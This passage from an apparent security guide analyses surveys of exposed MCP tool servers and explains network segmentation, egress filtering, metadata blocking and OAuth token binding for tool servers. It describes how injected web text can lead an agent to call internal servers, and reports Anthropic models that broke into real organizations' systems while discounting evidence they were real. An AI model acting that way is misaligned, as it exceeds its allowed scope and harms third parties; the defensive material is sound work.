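
### Padilla's survey of July 2026

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including website certificate records, software repositories, tool server directories and search engines for internet-connected machines. A program sent each address the opening handshake that MCP still used at the time, and a valid reply confirmed that an MCP server was running there. Four runs between 15 and 24 July confirmed 640 different servers.

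Padilla ran 34 automated test modules on 414 of the servers. The others refused the probes, sent malformed replies or had gone offline. Padilla checked the stronger findings by hand and filed 68 reportable flaws, 19 of which were public when the paper appeared. The modules flagged SSRF on 29 servers (7%) and command injection on 38 (9%), but Padilla calls these counts estimates because nobody has measured how often the modules are wrong.

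Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, the standard by which a login service issues tokens to clients. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an access key, although Padilla sometimes describes these servers as unauthenticated. In the third run, Padilla separately counted the servers that let anyone call their tools without credentials, and found 106 among 464 confirmed servers (22.8%). The share open in practice is probably somewhat higher, since some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess.

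The sample also inflates the 91.8% figure, because Padilla excluded servers that required credentials on the first request. This left out many of the servers that use OAuth.

Across all 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that offered shell command execution without requiring credentials. One server can offer many such tools, and the 687 probably belong to far fewer servers, since only 41 servers had the paper's "critical" rating for open shell access in the third run. An attacker doesn't need a command-injection flaw on those servers, because the tools are designed to run commands. Padilla did not test how far an attacker could get from there.

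One of the published SSRF findings concerns epwforge, a document-processing server with a tool that fetches any address. When Padilla pointed the tool at Amazon's metadata service, it took 11.9 seconds to respond, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison address. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, the machine's cloud credentials. The delay is good evidence that the server treated the address differently and probably tried to connect, but weak evidence that anything answered. A metadata service normally replies within milliseconds, and a wait of many seconds is more typical of a connection that gets no response. Padilla did not retrieve any metadata, for ethical reasons, so the finding does not show that an attacker could have obtained credentials. The same doubt applies to any of the other 28 servers that the module flagged by response time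 alone.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not answer as tool servers on 24 July. Padilla attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as previews, automated test runs and developers' laptops. Some of the missing servers may have been offline only briefly. The scanner's success rate probably varied too, because the number of confirmed servers had risen from 140 to 464 between the second and third runs, while the list of candidate addresses grew by only 13%. Servers with a critical rating disappeared less often (nine of 41).

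### Why the shares without authentication differ

Zhou and colleagues, who found the open customer-records server, published a larger survey in May 2026. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that Padilla also used, for traces of MCP traffic and found 28,715 candidate addresses. A handshake confirmed 7,973 live servers. In a random sample of 100, only one was not a tool server. Of the live servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or key and 30.45% used OAuth.

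The share without OAuth was therefore about 70%, well below Padilla's 91.8%, but the share without any authentication was well above Padilla's 22.8%. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, took 179 addresses from two public directories and could reach 76. Only seven of those listed their tools without a login, a lower share than in either of the other two studies.

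| Study | Where the servers came from | Servers | Open without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two internet search engines | 7,973 | 40.55% |
| Padilla, third run | Eleven mixed sources | 464 | 22.8% |
| Sohail | Two directories of tool servers | 76 | 9.2% |

The differences make sense given where the servers came from. FOFA and Shodan index whatever responds at an internet address, including experiments their owners have forgotten, and most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected looked like tests or demonstrations. Sohail studied servers that somebody had chosen to list. Most of them also ran on Smithery, a commercial platform that requires a login for the servers it hosts. Of the 56 Smithery servers that Sohail reached, 53 required credentials and the other three failed to connect. Only ten of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere required credentials.

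The surveys may also define "open" differently. Padilla counted servers whose tools ran without credentials, while Zhou and colleagues, by Padilla's account, called no tools in their scan. A server that lists its tools publicly but requires a key to call them could therefore count as open in Zhou's survey and protected in Padilla's.

Zhou and colleagues also counted addresses, and one operator can have several. When they looked closely at 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they removed 387 as duplicates. If duplicates are as common among the open servers, a few operators with many copies could account for much of the 40.55%.

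Servers that require OAuth can also be open to attack. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers by hand and with a detection program, and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, let anyone register a new client with a return address of their choice. If an attacker registers such a client and gets a user to approve it, the login service sends the attacker a code that can be exchanged for the user's token. On 81 servers, the client could skip or weaken the check that ties this code to the program that asked for it, and 72 servers did not show the user where the code would go.

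These 119 servers were left from 2,428 after several exclusions. Zhou and colleagues could test only servers that let clients register automatically, and strict company access controls kept them out of another 316. The best-protected servers are therefore probably missing, so the finding that every server had a flaw should not be extended to OAuth servers in general. The most common flaw also requires a user to approve something, and it gives the attacker only that user's access to one tool server, whereas an open shell tool gives the attacker access to the server's network.

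### What a concentration index of 0.736 measures

Sohail's main result concerns where the servers are hosted. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market, is the sum of the squared market shares. It is 1 if one company has everything and 1/n if n companies have equal shares. Sohail applied it to the networks that the 76 servers' addresses belong to. Cloudflare's network had 65 of them, three other networks had three each and two had one each, so the index is

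(65/76)² + 3 × (3/76)² + 2 × (1/76)² ≈ 0.736.

This is about as concentrated as a market with 1.4 equally sized companies, and far above 0.25, Sohail's threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Much of the result comes from the sample, because 150 of the 179 addresses were from Smithery's directory. All 56 of the Smithery servers that answered share one Smithery domain, and none of the 20 from the other directory, the official MCP registry, use it. If all 56 are on Cloudflare's network, as the counts suggest, the official registry's servers alone give

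(9/20)² + 3 × (3/20)² + 2 × (1/20)² = 0.275,

which is only just above the threshold. Sohail also dates the measurements to June 2025, so they are a year older than Padilla's.

A high index does not mean that an attacker can move easily from one server to the next. Cloudflare customers do not share a private network as two containers on one bridge do, so an attacker who takes over one customer's server can normally reach another's only through its public address. That address may not show where the server runs, because Cloudflare often forwards traffic to machines elsewhere. Conversely, an attacker could move freely among eight tool servers on one container network, and this would not affect the index.

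Shared hosting creates a common point of failure. An outage at Cloudflare would cut off most of the servers in the sample, and a flaw in Smithery's login system could affect every server behind it. Another drawback, according to Sohail, is that outsiders cannot inspect tools behind a login. The scanner could examine only the seven open servers, where it found nothing malicious.

### The repeated figures for SSRF

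Articles about MCP often state that roughly a third of tool servers are open to SSRF or have unrestricted network access. Some put the figure at 30%, which comes from *MCP Servers*, a March 2025 blog post by the security company Equixly. Equixly spent a month testing "some of the most popular" tool servers and reported that 30% fetched any address they were given. It did not publish how many servers it tested or their names.

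The post lists command injection at 43%, SSRF at 30%, access to forbidden files at 22% and other problems at 5%, which add up to exactly 100%. Shares of servers normally wouldn't add up to 100%, because one server can have several flaws and another none. The figures look more like shares of the flaws that Equixly found, in which case the 30% doesn't measure how many servers have an SSRF flaw. *MCP-38* repeats the 30% figure as a share of tested servers and credits it to a different website.

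*MCP-38* also repeats a figure of 33% for unrestricted network access, from Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025). Docker attributes the figure to academic research without naming the study, so it can't be checked and is best dropped.

A third figure, 36.7%, is attributed to the security company BlueRock, which examined more than 7,000 servers. The website OpenClawAI calls the 36.7% "potentially vulnerable", and Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* describes the finding as "unbounded network fetch behavior". Both phrases suggest that BlueRock counted servers that could fetch any address, without showing that a forged request reached anything. Because the test isn't described, this figure can't be used as a rate of SSRF flaws either.

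Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, found network functions in the source code of 1,438 of 2,562 tool servers (56%). Any server that reads web pages must contain such functions, however carefully it checks addresses. The figure is therefore not a count of flawed servers, though counts of network code are sometimes mistaken for that.

Studies that look for flaws in source code disagree too. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that between 3.1% and 8.6% of about 19,000 code repositories contain at least one exploitable flaw. Only 4.1% of the flaws its AI system flagged proved exploitable. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) used their own AI-assisted program to report 27,123 flaws in 10,121 servers, and 124 of the 150 they tested in a sandbox proved exploitable, a much higher rate. They assume an attacker who can already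 call the server's tools, which makes more flaws count, and they warn that their totals do not measure how common vulnerabilities are.

That leaves Padilla's 7% as the most usable SSRF figure for live servers. It applies to servers that a stranger can connect to. Some of the 29 cases may be based on response times.

### What the surveys cannot see

An internet scan of the example deployment would find one of its eight tool servers, the order-status server. The scan could not show whether the customer-records server requires credentials, or that all fifteen connections from the exposed tier to the internal tier are open.

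Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they miss servers behind firewalls and on private networks. Padilla's and Sohail's methods miss them too. Internal servers appear in such surveys only after their isolation has failed, as the customer-records server did. Their operators may leave authentication off more often than others because they trust the network to keep strangers out, or they may be more careful than the hobbyists who run many of the servers found in public scans. Nobody has measured which is true, so the 40.55% figure cannot be used to estimate the share of internal servers that would accept a call from a compromised neighbour.

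Source code doesn't show which containers share a server's network either, because the operator decides that at deployment. Backslash Security warned in 2025 about tool servers that listen on all of a machine's network addresses, which opens them to everyone on the same local network. This is the normal setting for a server in a container, and the danger depends on which other containers share the network. It is unknown how many companies run their tool servers on a single undivided network.

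The surveys also provide little evidence about which servers real hosts combine, although attacks through the model's context depend on the combination. Zha and colleagues looked for dangerous combinations of tools, but only within a single server. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined the code of 1,723 hosts and found that 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file. The published code doesn't include the operator's entries in that file. Only 37.2% of the hosts can pause for a person's approval before a tool runs. If injected text makes the model call an internal server, the other hosts have no approval step to stop the call.

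*MCP Poses Security Risks* reports a study by the security company Pynt in which the chance of an exploitable configuration was 36% with two servers, 52% with three, 71% with five and 92% with ten. If each server independently had a 22% chance of causing a problem, the chance of at least one problem would be 39%, 53%, 71% and 92%, which is almost the same series. The rise may therefore reflect little more than the number of servers, and the figures do not measure how often a page reader and a customer-records server share a host.

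## Dividing the network

An operator can count the open connections inside its own deployment, information that surveys can't provide. In the example deployment, each of the eight tool servers can open a connection to the other seven, which makes 8 × 7 = 56 directed paths, none of which the agent's work uses. (The earlier count of 36 pairs included the host and ignored direction.) Fifteen of these paths lead from an exposed server to an internal one, and fifteen lead back. Six connect the exposed servers to each other, and twenty connect the internal ones.

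Segmentation divides a network so that only listed components can connect to each other. The operator of the example deployment could do it in three steps.

1. Create one network for the exposed servers and another for the internal ones, and connect the host to both. This removes the 30 paths between the tiers.
2. Deny every connection that no rule allows, incoming or outgoing. This removes the other 26 paths, but it also cuts the host off from all eight servers, so the agent stops working.
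3. Allow the connections that the work needs, one at a time.

The list in the third step is short. The host has to reach the eight tool servers and the service that runs the model, and partners have to reach the order-status server. The page reader needs public websites, the order-status server needs its database, and the support-mailbox reader and outgoing-email server need the mail system. This example assumes that the other four internal servers keep their data in their own containers and so need no outgoing connections.

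| Direct connections | One flat network | One network per tier | Default denial and a short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed server to internal server | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal server to exposed server | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Between exposed servers | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Between internal servers | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **All server-to-server paths** | **56** | **26** | **0** |
| Host to server | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Server to host | 8 | 8 | 0 |
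| Servers that can reach any website | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The first step blocks the direct path from the page reader to the customer records. The second matters because some servers hold secrets that others in the same tier do not. Without it, an intruder in the page reader, which holds no secrets, could attack the order-status server and use its database password to read every partner's orders.

### Separate networks in Docker

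In a Compose file, the operator defines networks and lists the ones that each service joins. Containers on different bridge networks can connect to each other only through published ports. Docker demonstrates this with four containers. One sends two test packets to a container on another network and gets no reply, while a container that has joined both networks gets replies from all the others.

The operator can also mark a network as internal. According to Docker, containers on an internal network have no default route, and firewall rules drop all traffic to and from other networks. A captured customer-records server could then no longer send its data directly to the internet. In the example deployment, this setting accounts for the drop from eight servers to three in the last row of the table, but it also stops the outgoing-email server from sending mail. The operator would have to connect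 that server to a second, ordinary network as well, and Docker notes that a container can still reach the internet through such a connection.

Containers on an internal network can still reach the machine they run on. The network's gateway address belongs to that machine, and the containers can reach any service that listens on it. A database that the operator runs directly on the machine may therefore be open to every container on the network.

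Docker networks cannot restrict the direction of connections or limit them to an allowed list, so the 26 paths inside the tiers remain. The operator can remove them by giving each tool server its own network, with the host as the only other member. This takes eight networks and leaves no server-to-server paths, but each server can still open a connection to the host. If the host has a web page where employees type their requests, a captured server can attack that page. Docker can also block all connections between containers on a bridge network, but this would block the host's calls too.

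### Network policies in Kubernetes

Kubernetes can fully enforce the last column of the table because its rules treat incoming and outgoing connections separately. A network policy selects pods by label and lists the connections they may accept or open. Once a policy applies to a pod in one direction, Kubernetes allows only the listed connections in that direction and the replies to them. A default-deny policy selects every pod in a namespace (a named division of the cluster) and lists no allowed connections.

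A connection between two pods needs permission at both ends. The host's policy has to allow the outgoing call, and the customer-records server's policy has to allow the incoming one. Writing both policies takes more work, but it protects against mistakes. If somebody accidentally opens the customer-records server to every pod, the page reader's own policy still stops it from connecting.

Policies only add permissions. If two policies apply to the same pod, the pod gets everything that either one allows. An "allow all" policy added temporarily for debugging therefore stays in force until somebody deletes it, whatever other policies the operator writes.

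Several details of the format are easy to get wrong:

- A policy that denies all outgoing connections also blocks name lookups, so the host can no longer find `records` by name until the operator allows them.
- If a policy doesn't state which directions it covers, it always covers incoming connections but covers outgoing ones only if it contains an outgoing rule. A policy that someone meant as a complete ban, with no rules in it, then leaves outgoing connections open.
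- In one of the manual's examples, a rule admits pods labelled `client` in the namespaces of a user called Alice. One extra hyphen splits it into two rules, which admit every `client` pod in the local namespace and every pod of any kind in Alice's.

The rules also identify pods by their labels, so anyone who can create a pod with the host's label in the right namespace can give it the host's network access. Mutual TLS would require the pod to authenticate with a certificate.

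### Filtering what goes out

An egress proxy, a program that makes outgoing connections on a server's behalf, can let the page reader open any public website while blocking connections to internal addresses. Permit's *Security* describes the order of checks in one such proxy.

1. The proxy rejects internal addresses and internal name endings, including unusual spellings of them, before it looks anything up.
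2. It checks whether a rule allows the request, and denies the request if none does.
3. It looks up the name and rejects the whole connection if any of the resulting addresses is internal.
4. It connects to the address that it has just checked.

These checks cover redirects and DNS rebinding, even if the page reader's own code does not. However, the proxy only controls traffic that passes through it. A program normally finds its proxy in an environment variable, but it can ignore that variable and connect directly. Permit therefore advises operators to add network rules that block every other way out. Syed's draft on MCP security also recommends enforcing egress restrictions at the operating-system or container level, independently of any check in the tool server.

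According to Stacklok's *Network isolation*, ToolHive, a program for running tool servers in containers, puts each server on its own internal network. A proxy and a name server connect that network to a shared external one. The tool server has no other route out, so connections that don't use the proxy fail. A server's profile lists where it may connect. The profile for GitHub's tool server, for example, allows only two GitHub domains and one port. If neither the operator nor the registry supplies a profile, ToolHive allows web requests to all outside addresses.

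All the proxies share the external network, so the separation between servers also depends on the proxies. A page reader that is allowed to request any web address can use its outgoing proxy to contact the customer-records server's incoming proxy. The incoming proxy should reject the request because it accepts only a few local names by default, but an operator should test this.

The proxy can become a confused deputy because it can connect to places that the tool server cannot reach. In March 2026, ToolHive's developers made the proxy refuse connections to the host machine's addresses. According to their commit message, reproduced in Coveralls (2026), they did this to prevent lateral movement from a compromised tool server to services on the host. They observed that operators who had allowed all outgoing traffic had meant to allow access to the internet, not the host. Operators can still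 allow access to the host's addresses with a separate option, but it opens every port on them, whatever the profile allows.

ToolHive's filter handles only web traffic. If the customer-records server needs to query a separate database in the database's own protocol, the operator has to switch the filter off for that server. The server with the most sensitive data may then have the fewest limits on outgoing connections, unless the operator adds other network rules.

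Allowing a domain allows traffic to every account hosted there. A compromised server that may contact only GitHub can still copy data to an attacker's public repository. A proxy that doesn't decrypt encrypted traffic can check only the domain, so it cannot tell one repository from another.

### Blocking the metadata address

The cloud metadata service needs its own rule. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* notes that pods can reach it by default on Amazon's, Microsoft's, Google's and DigitalOcean's clouds. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* describes two remedies for Amazon's cloud, either a network policy that blocks the address or the newer version of the service with its one-hop limit.

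The hop limit depends on the machine's configuration. Amazon Linux 2023 defaults to two hops so that containers can use the instance metadata service, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. EKS Auto Mode, a form of Amazon's managed Kubernetes, sets the limit to one, but this doesn't restrict pods that use the machine's own network, according to AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane*. When the security company Latacora tested ECS, Amazon's other container service, it found that a one-hop limit didn't always block access there either, because the result depended on the networking mode. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) lists the modes.

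An operator should therefore use both remedies. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* recommends a network policy as a second layer behind the hop limit. The policy should cover both addresses of Amazon's metadata service, because a rule for the IPv4 address, 169.254.169.254, doesn't affect the IPv6 address, fd00:ec2::254.

### How the division fails

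The simplest failure is a container connected to both networks. If staff want the page reader to open pages on an internal wiki and the operator connects it to the internal tier's network, that connection restores all five paths from the page reader to the internal servers. A monitoring program that watches both tiers creates a longer path. An intruder in the page reader would have to take over the monitor first, but could then reach everything from it.

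Two servers can also affect each other without connecting directly. Suppose the billing server reads from the same order database as the order-status server. An intruder in the order-status server can use that server's database account to read any billing data the account can access. The intruder can also write a prompt injection into an order's notes. When the agent later asks the billing server about that order, the injection enters the context from an internal server, whose content is supposed to come only from staff. A cache shared by all eight servers would create fifteen such indirect paths from the exposed tier to the internal one, though the table would still show zero.

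If an operator gives the page reader access to the web by allowing egress to every IPv4 address, the page reader can also reach private addresses and the metadata service. Internal servers with their own policies for incoming connections remain protected. The metadata service and any database outside the cluster have no such policy, so the operator has to exclude their addresses from the page reader's egress rule.

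Many tool servers listen on every address, according to TROOPERS's *Breaking the Control Plane*. If the container running such a server joins a second network, the server accepts calls from that network too. The outgoing-email server in the Docker example joined an ordinary network to send mail, so any other container on that network can now call it. The operator should instead give it a second network with no other members.

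Publishing a port has a similar effect, because it also opens the port to containers on other bridge networks, according to Docker's *Networking overview*. If the internal tier is on an ordinary bridge and a developer publishes the customer-records server's port for debugging, all three exposed servers can reach that server again through the machine's address. The port may stay open despite a firewall rule on the machine. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains that Docker diverts traffic for published ports before the rules of ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, can apply to it.

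A container with host networking bypasses the divided network because it shares the machine's own network connection, and Docker creates no isolation rules for it. In Kubernetes, most network plugins treat such a pod's traffic as traffic from the machine, which policies always allow to reach the pods on that machine. A page reader with host networking could therefore call the customer-records server on the same machine despite a correct policy. If an operator chooses host networking, ToolHive drops its isolation and logs a warning. If the operator has also explicitly asked for isolation, ToolHive refuses to start the server, which is safer because people overlook warnings.

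Tool servers that use stdio can also run outside the boundary. Docker's *MCP gateway* warns that when an agent works in one of Docker's sandboxes, its local stdio servers run on the host machine, with access to the host's files and network. An operator who has sealed the sandbox may not realize that these servers run outside it.

A network policy may exist without having any effect. Kubernetes stores policies but leaves enforcement to a network plugin. If the plugin doesn't support them, Kubernetes still accepts the policy, and all connections stay open. This was the default on the cloud platform Virtuozzo with Kubernetes versions up to 1.29, because its standard plugin, Flannel, did not support policies (Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*). Even with a suitable plugin, a pod may start unprotected if the plugin hasn't finished processing a new policy, and existing connections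 may stay open after the rules change.

### Testing from inside each container

These failures may not show up in the network's configuration file. Kubernetes has no standard tool for checking which pods can reach each other, and its network policies don't log blocked connections, so the operator has to test the connections by trying them.

From each of the eight tool servers, a test script can try to reach ten targets: the other seven servers, the host, the metadata address and an outside website. With the full list of rules in Kubernetes, all 80 direct attempts should fail, and only the page reader should open the website through its proxy. In Docker, the eight attempts to reach the host may succeed. The script should also check which services respond at the machine's own address. Neither an internal Docker network nor a Kubernetes policy blocks that address, so those services need their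 own protection.

Connection tests have to start inside the tool server's container, because a test from the operator's laptop takes a different path. `docker compose exec` runs a program in an existing container. Many tool servers' containers have no program suitable for testing, in which case the operator can start a temporary container on the same network. In Kubernetes, the temporary pod needs the same namespace and labels as the server it stands in for, or different network policies will apply to it.

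A connection attempt can fail even when the target is reachable. In Docker's demonstration, the container on both networks couldn't find one of its neighbours by name but reached it by IP address, so the script should try both. It should also open a real connection to the tool server's port rather than rely on ping, because Kubernetes doesn't define how network policies affect the protocol ping uses. A ping may fail where a tool call would succeed, or the reverse.

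| Result of the attempt | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| No answer before the time limit | A rule blocked the connection, or the server is down |
| Connection refused | The path may be open, with nothing listening on that port |
| A request for credentials | The path is open, and only authentication protects the server |
| A list of tools | The path is open and the server is unprotected |

The operator can tell a blocked path from a broken server by running the same attempt from the host at the same time. If the host gets through and the page reader doesn't, the rule works. The operator can also remove the policy briefly in a test copy of the deployment and confirm that the script then reports an open path. *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods* (dylanmtaylor, 2025) describes a request to the metadata address that times out with the policy in place and returns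 information about the machine without it.

The script has to try both versions of the metadata service. In sample output from Datadog's testing tool, a pod could connect to Amazon's older version but received no credentials. A test that checked only for credentials would have passed, even though the network path was open and the newer version might have responded.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 show what can happen when nobody makes these checks. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Models broke into the real systems of three organizations, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that the connection was open. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident,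 from January, and concluded that the models had also been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now requires a check of the isolation before every such test. One attempted connection from inside the environment would have revealed that the boundary asserted in the prompt did not exist.

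Tool-server deployments change more often than test environments, so the operator should repeat even a successful test whenever a server, network or policy changes. The test should cover both newly started containers and those that have been running for a while.

### A host that may contact both tiers

When the network is properly divided, the page reader cannot deliver a forged request to the customer-records server, however badly it checks addresses and even if text on a web page leads the model to supply the internal address. An intruder who runs code in the page reader's container can reach public websites but not the other tool servers, and cannot collect the machine's credentials from the metadata service.

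Division also makes intrusions easier to notice. No task needs a connection between two tool servers, so any attempt at one suggests a mistake or an intruder. Some network plugins can log these attempts. Every legitimate call to an internal server now comes from the host, so a call that appears in the customer-records server's log but not in the host's deserves immediate attention.

The attack through the model's context still works in full, because all three of its calls start at the host and use connections on the allowed list. The page reader's egress filter doesn't stop the last step, because the attacker's site is a public website. With the credentials assumed earlier, one successful injection can still reach 13,640 items, the same number as on the flat network. *MCP-38* makes the same point about the theft from private GitHub repositories, where sandbox isolation didn't help because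 the agent itself carried out the privileged actions.

As long as one host serves both tiers, a network rule cannot distinguish a call that a hostile page prompted from one that the employee wanted, because the rule can check only the source, destination and port, which are the same for each.

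## Authentication between tiers of tool servers

An access token is a credential that the client sends with each call. Unlike a network rule, a token can identify the user, the server that may accept it and the actions it permits. If the customer-records server checks a token on every call, an intruder in the page reader cannot read customer records with network access alone.

### How a client gets a token

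MCP takes its authorization rules from OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The official Model Context Protocol specification gives each participant a role:

- The employee is the resource owner, the person on whose behalf the client acts.
- The client obtains a token and sends it with every request.
- The authorization server logs the employee in, asks for approval where necessary and issues the token.
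- The tool server is the resource server, which checks the token before it runs anything.

The authorization server can run alongside a tool server or separately. Suppose the example deployment has one authorization server for all eight tool servers. The client's first contact with the customer-records server then runs as follows, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it with the status code 401 and may include the address of a metadata document.
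2. The client fetches that document, which lists the authorization servers that the tool server trusts. It picks one and fetches that server's own metadata to find out where to log in and where to collect tokens.
3. The client generates a random secret, the verifier, and opens the login page in the employee's browser. Its request includes a hash of the verifier and a field called `resource`, which contains the address of the customer-records server.
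4. The employee logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code.
5. The client sends the code, the verifier and the `resource` field to the authorization server and receives a token.
6. The client repeats its original request with the token, and includes the token in every later request.

The verifier is part of a mechanism called PKCE. Someone who intercepts the code in the browser can't exchange it for a token without the verifier, which the client hasn't sent yet.

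The first two steps also give an attacker a new way across a divided network. An intruder in the page reader can answer a call with a 401 and a metadata address on the internal network. The client then fetches that address from the host, which may contact both tiers. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this a form of SSRF and recommends that clients block private addresses. But that could also block the company's own authorization server, which may well have a private address. In a deployment this small, the operator can instead give the clients a fixed list of metadata addresses and authorization servers and have them ignore all others.

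### Audience binding

Audience binding restricts a token to one named server, and every other server must reject it. The client names the customer-records server in the `resource` field, and the authorization server writes that name into the token's audience field and signs the token. When the customer-records server receives the token, it checks the signature and expiry time, and confirms that the audience is its own address.

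The audience check matters most when many tool servers trust the same authorization server. A token issued for the page reader has a valid signature and may identify an employee who is allowed to read customer records, so the audience is the only sign that the customer-records server should refuse it.

With this check in place, an intruder who copies a token from a call to the page reader can use it only on the page reader, which the intruder already controls.

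Clients must always send the `resource` field, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that tokens are bound to an audience only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". An authorization server that ignores the field may issue tokens with no audience or with the same audience for every server. A tool server that follows the rules must then reject them, unless it can confirm in some other way that it is the intended recipient. A developer might turn this check off to get the agent working again, and the server would then accept tokens meant for any other server. The operator can test for this by requesting a token for one tool server and trying it on the other seven.

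### What "optional" means

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes authorization "OPTIONAL", so a customer-records server that runs its tools for anyone who connects breaks no mandatory rule. Servers that support authorization over HTTP *should* follow the OAuth rules, so one that accepts a fixed key instead departs only from a recommendation. Servers that use stdio should take credentials from the environment instead of using OAuth.

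The audience check and the ban on forwarding tokens are mandatory only for servers that implement these authorization rules. An operator can't assume that a tool server checks tokens just because it supports MCP. About 70% of the live servers in Zhou and colleagues' survey didn't use OAuth.

### Four requests to the customer-records server

Assume that the customer-records server implements the rules correctly and that the network lets every request through.

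| Request | What the server finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The page reader relays a forged request without a token | No credential | Refused with 401 |
| An intruder sends a token issued for the page reader | Wrong audience | Refused with 401 |
| The page reader's own code forwards the user's token | Wrong audience | Refused with 401 |
| The client sends a valid token after a web page has misled the model | Correct user, audience and permissions | Accepted |

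The same token may arrive in the same kind of request whether it was stolen or forwarded. The page reader's developer may have forwarded it for a good reason, such as looking up a customer the employee is entitled to see. The customer-records server can't distinguish that from theft, so it has to refuse both.

The misled client's request succeeds because the employee did approve the client's access and the client did send the call. Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that OAuth records the user's consent once, when the authorization server issues the grant, and that the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later. A stronger login or a shorter token lifetime would not stop the request while the token is valid.

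Scopes, the permissions listed in a token, can limit what the misled client does. If the token allows only reading, a call that changes a record fails with status code 403, and the server should name the missing scope. The client should then request that scope from the authorization server, which may show the employee a consent page. A hostile web page can trigger this request by getting the model to attempt the change, and an employee who is used to consent pages may approve the request.

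Permissions also tend to accumulate. Under the July 2026 rules, a client that requests a new scope must include every scope it has requested before. This saves repeated consent pages, but a client that once needed to edit records may still be able to edit them when it later reads an untrusted website. The operator can avoid this by starting each task with a new, narrow grant.

### Forwarding a token and exchanging it

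Calls between tool servers are sometimes legitimate. For example, the operator might change the billing server to look up a customer's postal address on the customer-records server before writing an invoice. The simplest way to authenticate that call would be for the billing server to forward the token it received from the host.

Model Context Protocol forbids token passthrough, in which one server forwards a client's token to another, mainly because the receiving server would have to accept tokens issued for a different server. If the customer-records server accepted tokens issued for the billing server, an intruder in the billing server could use every token that arrived there. A client could also take its token straight to the customer-records server and avoid any limits that the billing server imposes, such as a maximum number of lookups per hour. The logs would be misleading too, because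 requests from the billing server would carry a token issued to the host's client.

Under the July 2026 rules, a tool server that calls another protected service must use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) complained that the June 2025 authorization rules gave no standard way to authenticate to another service while the security guidance forbade token passthrough, and that even official implementations couldn't follow that guidance.

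The billing server could log in as itself, but the customer-records server could then identify only the billing server, not the employee making the request. An employee with no right to see a customer's address might get it through the billing server, which is the same problem as with Hardy's compiler. OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) avoids this by keeping the employee's identity in the new token.

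1. The billing server sends the employee's token to the authorization server, together with a token that proves its own identity, and names the customer-records server as the target.
2. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether the billing server may call the customer-records server for this employee.
3. It issues a new token for that purpose, and the billing server sends it to the customer-records server.

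| Field | Token the billing server received | Token after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| User | Employee | Employee |
| Audience | Billing server | Customer-records server |
| Service acting for the user | None | Billing server |
| Scope | Create invoices | Read postal addresses |

The customer-records server can now refuse the lookup if either the employee or the billing server lacks permission. As API Evangelist's *Week of August 1* (2026) notes, the standard also supports nested delegation chains, so a token can record several services in order. When deciding whether to allow a request, a server may consider only the user and the latest service, and the earlier entries are for information. After the refund attack on three agents, such a record would help an investigator trace the request back to the reading agent.

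An overly permissive token-exchange policy would undo the benefit of audience binding. If the authorization server let the page reader exchange the tokens it receives for ones valid at the customer-records server, an intruder who controlled the page reader could use any such token to access the records. The policy should list the permitted pairs of servers. In this example, the only pair is the billing server calling the customer-records server.

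### Service identities and mutual TLS

A service identity identifies a program rather than a person. OAuth supports service identities through the client credentials grant, in which a program gets a token for itself. An example in the first MCP authorization rules, from March 2025, is an agent that checks a shop's inventory and doesn't need to act as any particular user (Model Context Protocol).

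Mutual TLS establishes the identity of both programs when they connect. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, only the server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the caller does this too. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* describes it as appropriate for known, fixed relationships between clients and servers, and the example deployment fits that description. MCP's authorization rules don't require mutual TLS, so the operator has to add it.

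Each container needs a certificate that an intruder elsewhere can't obtain. *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), from the security company Tigera, recommends identities that the platform issues rather than ones the program claims for itself. Tigera's own product uses SPIFFE, a standard for such identities. The platform checks which container is asking before it issues a certificate, usually a short-lived one. If it relies on pod labels for this check, anyone who can create a pod with the host's label may also get the host's certificate.

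If the customer-records server accepts only the host's certificate, the three requests from the page reader in the earlier table fail before the server checks a token. The misled client's request still succeeds because it comes from the host.

| What the server receives | What it proves about the caller | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A connection from an allowed address | It can send from that address | Which program is sending |
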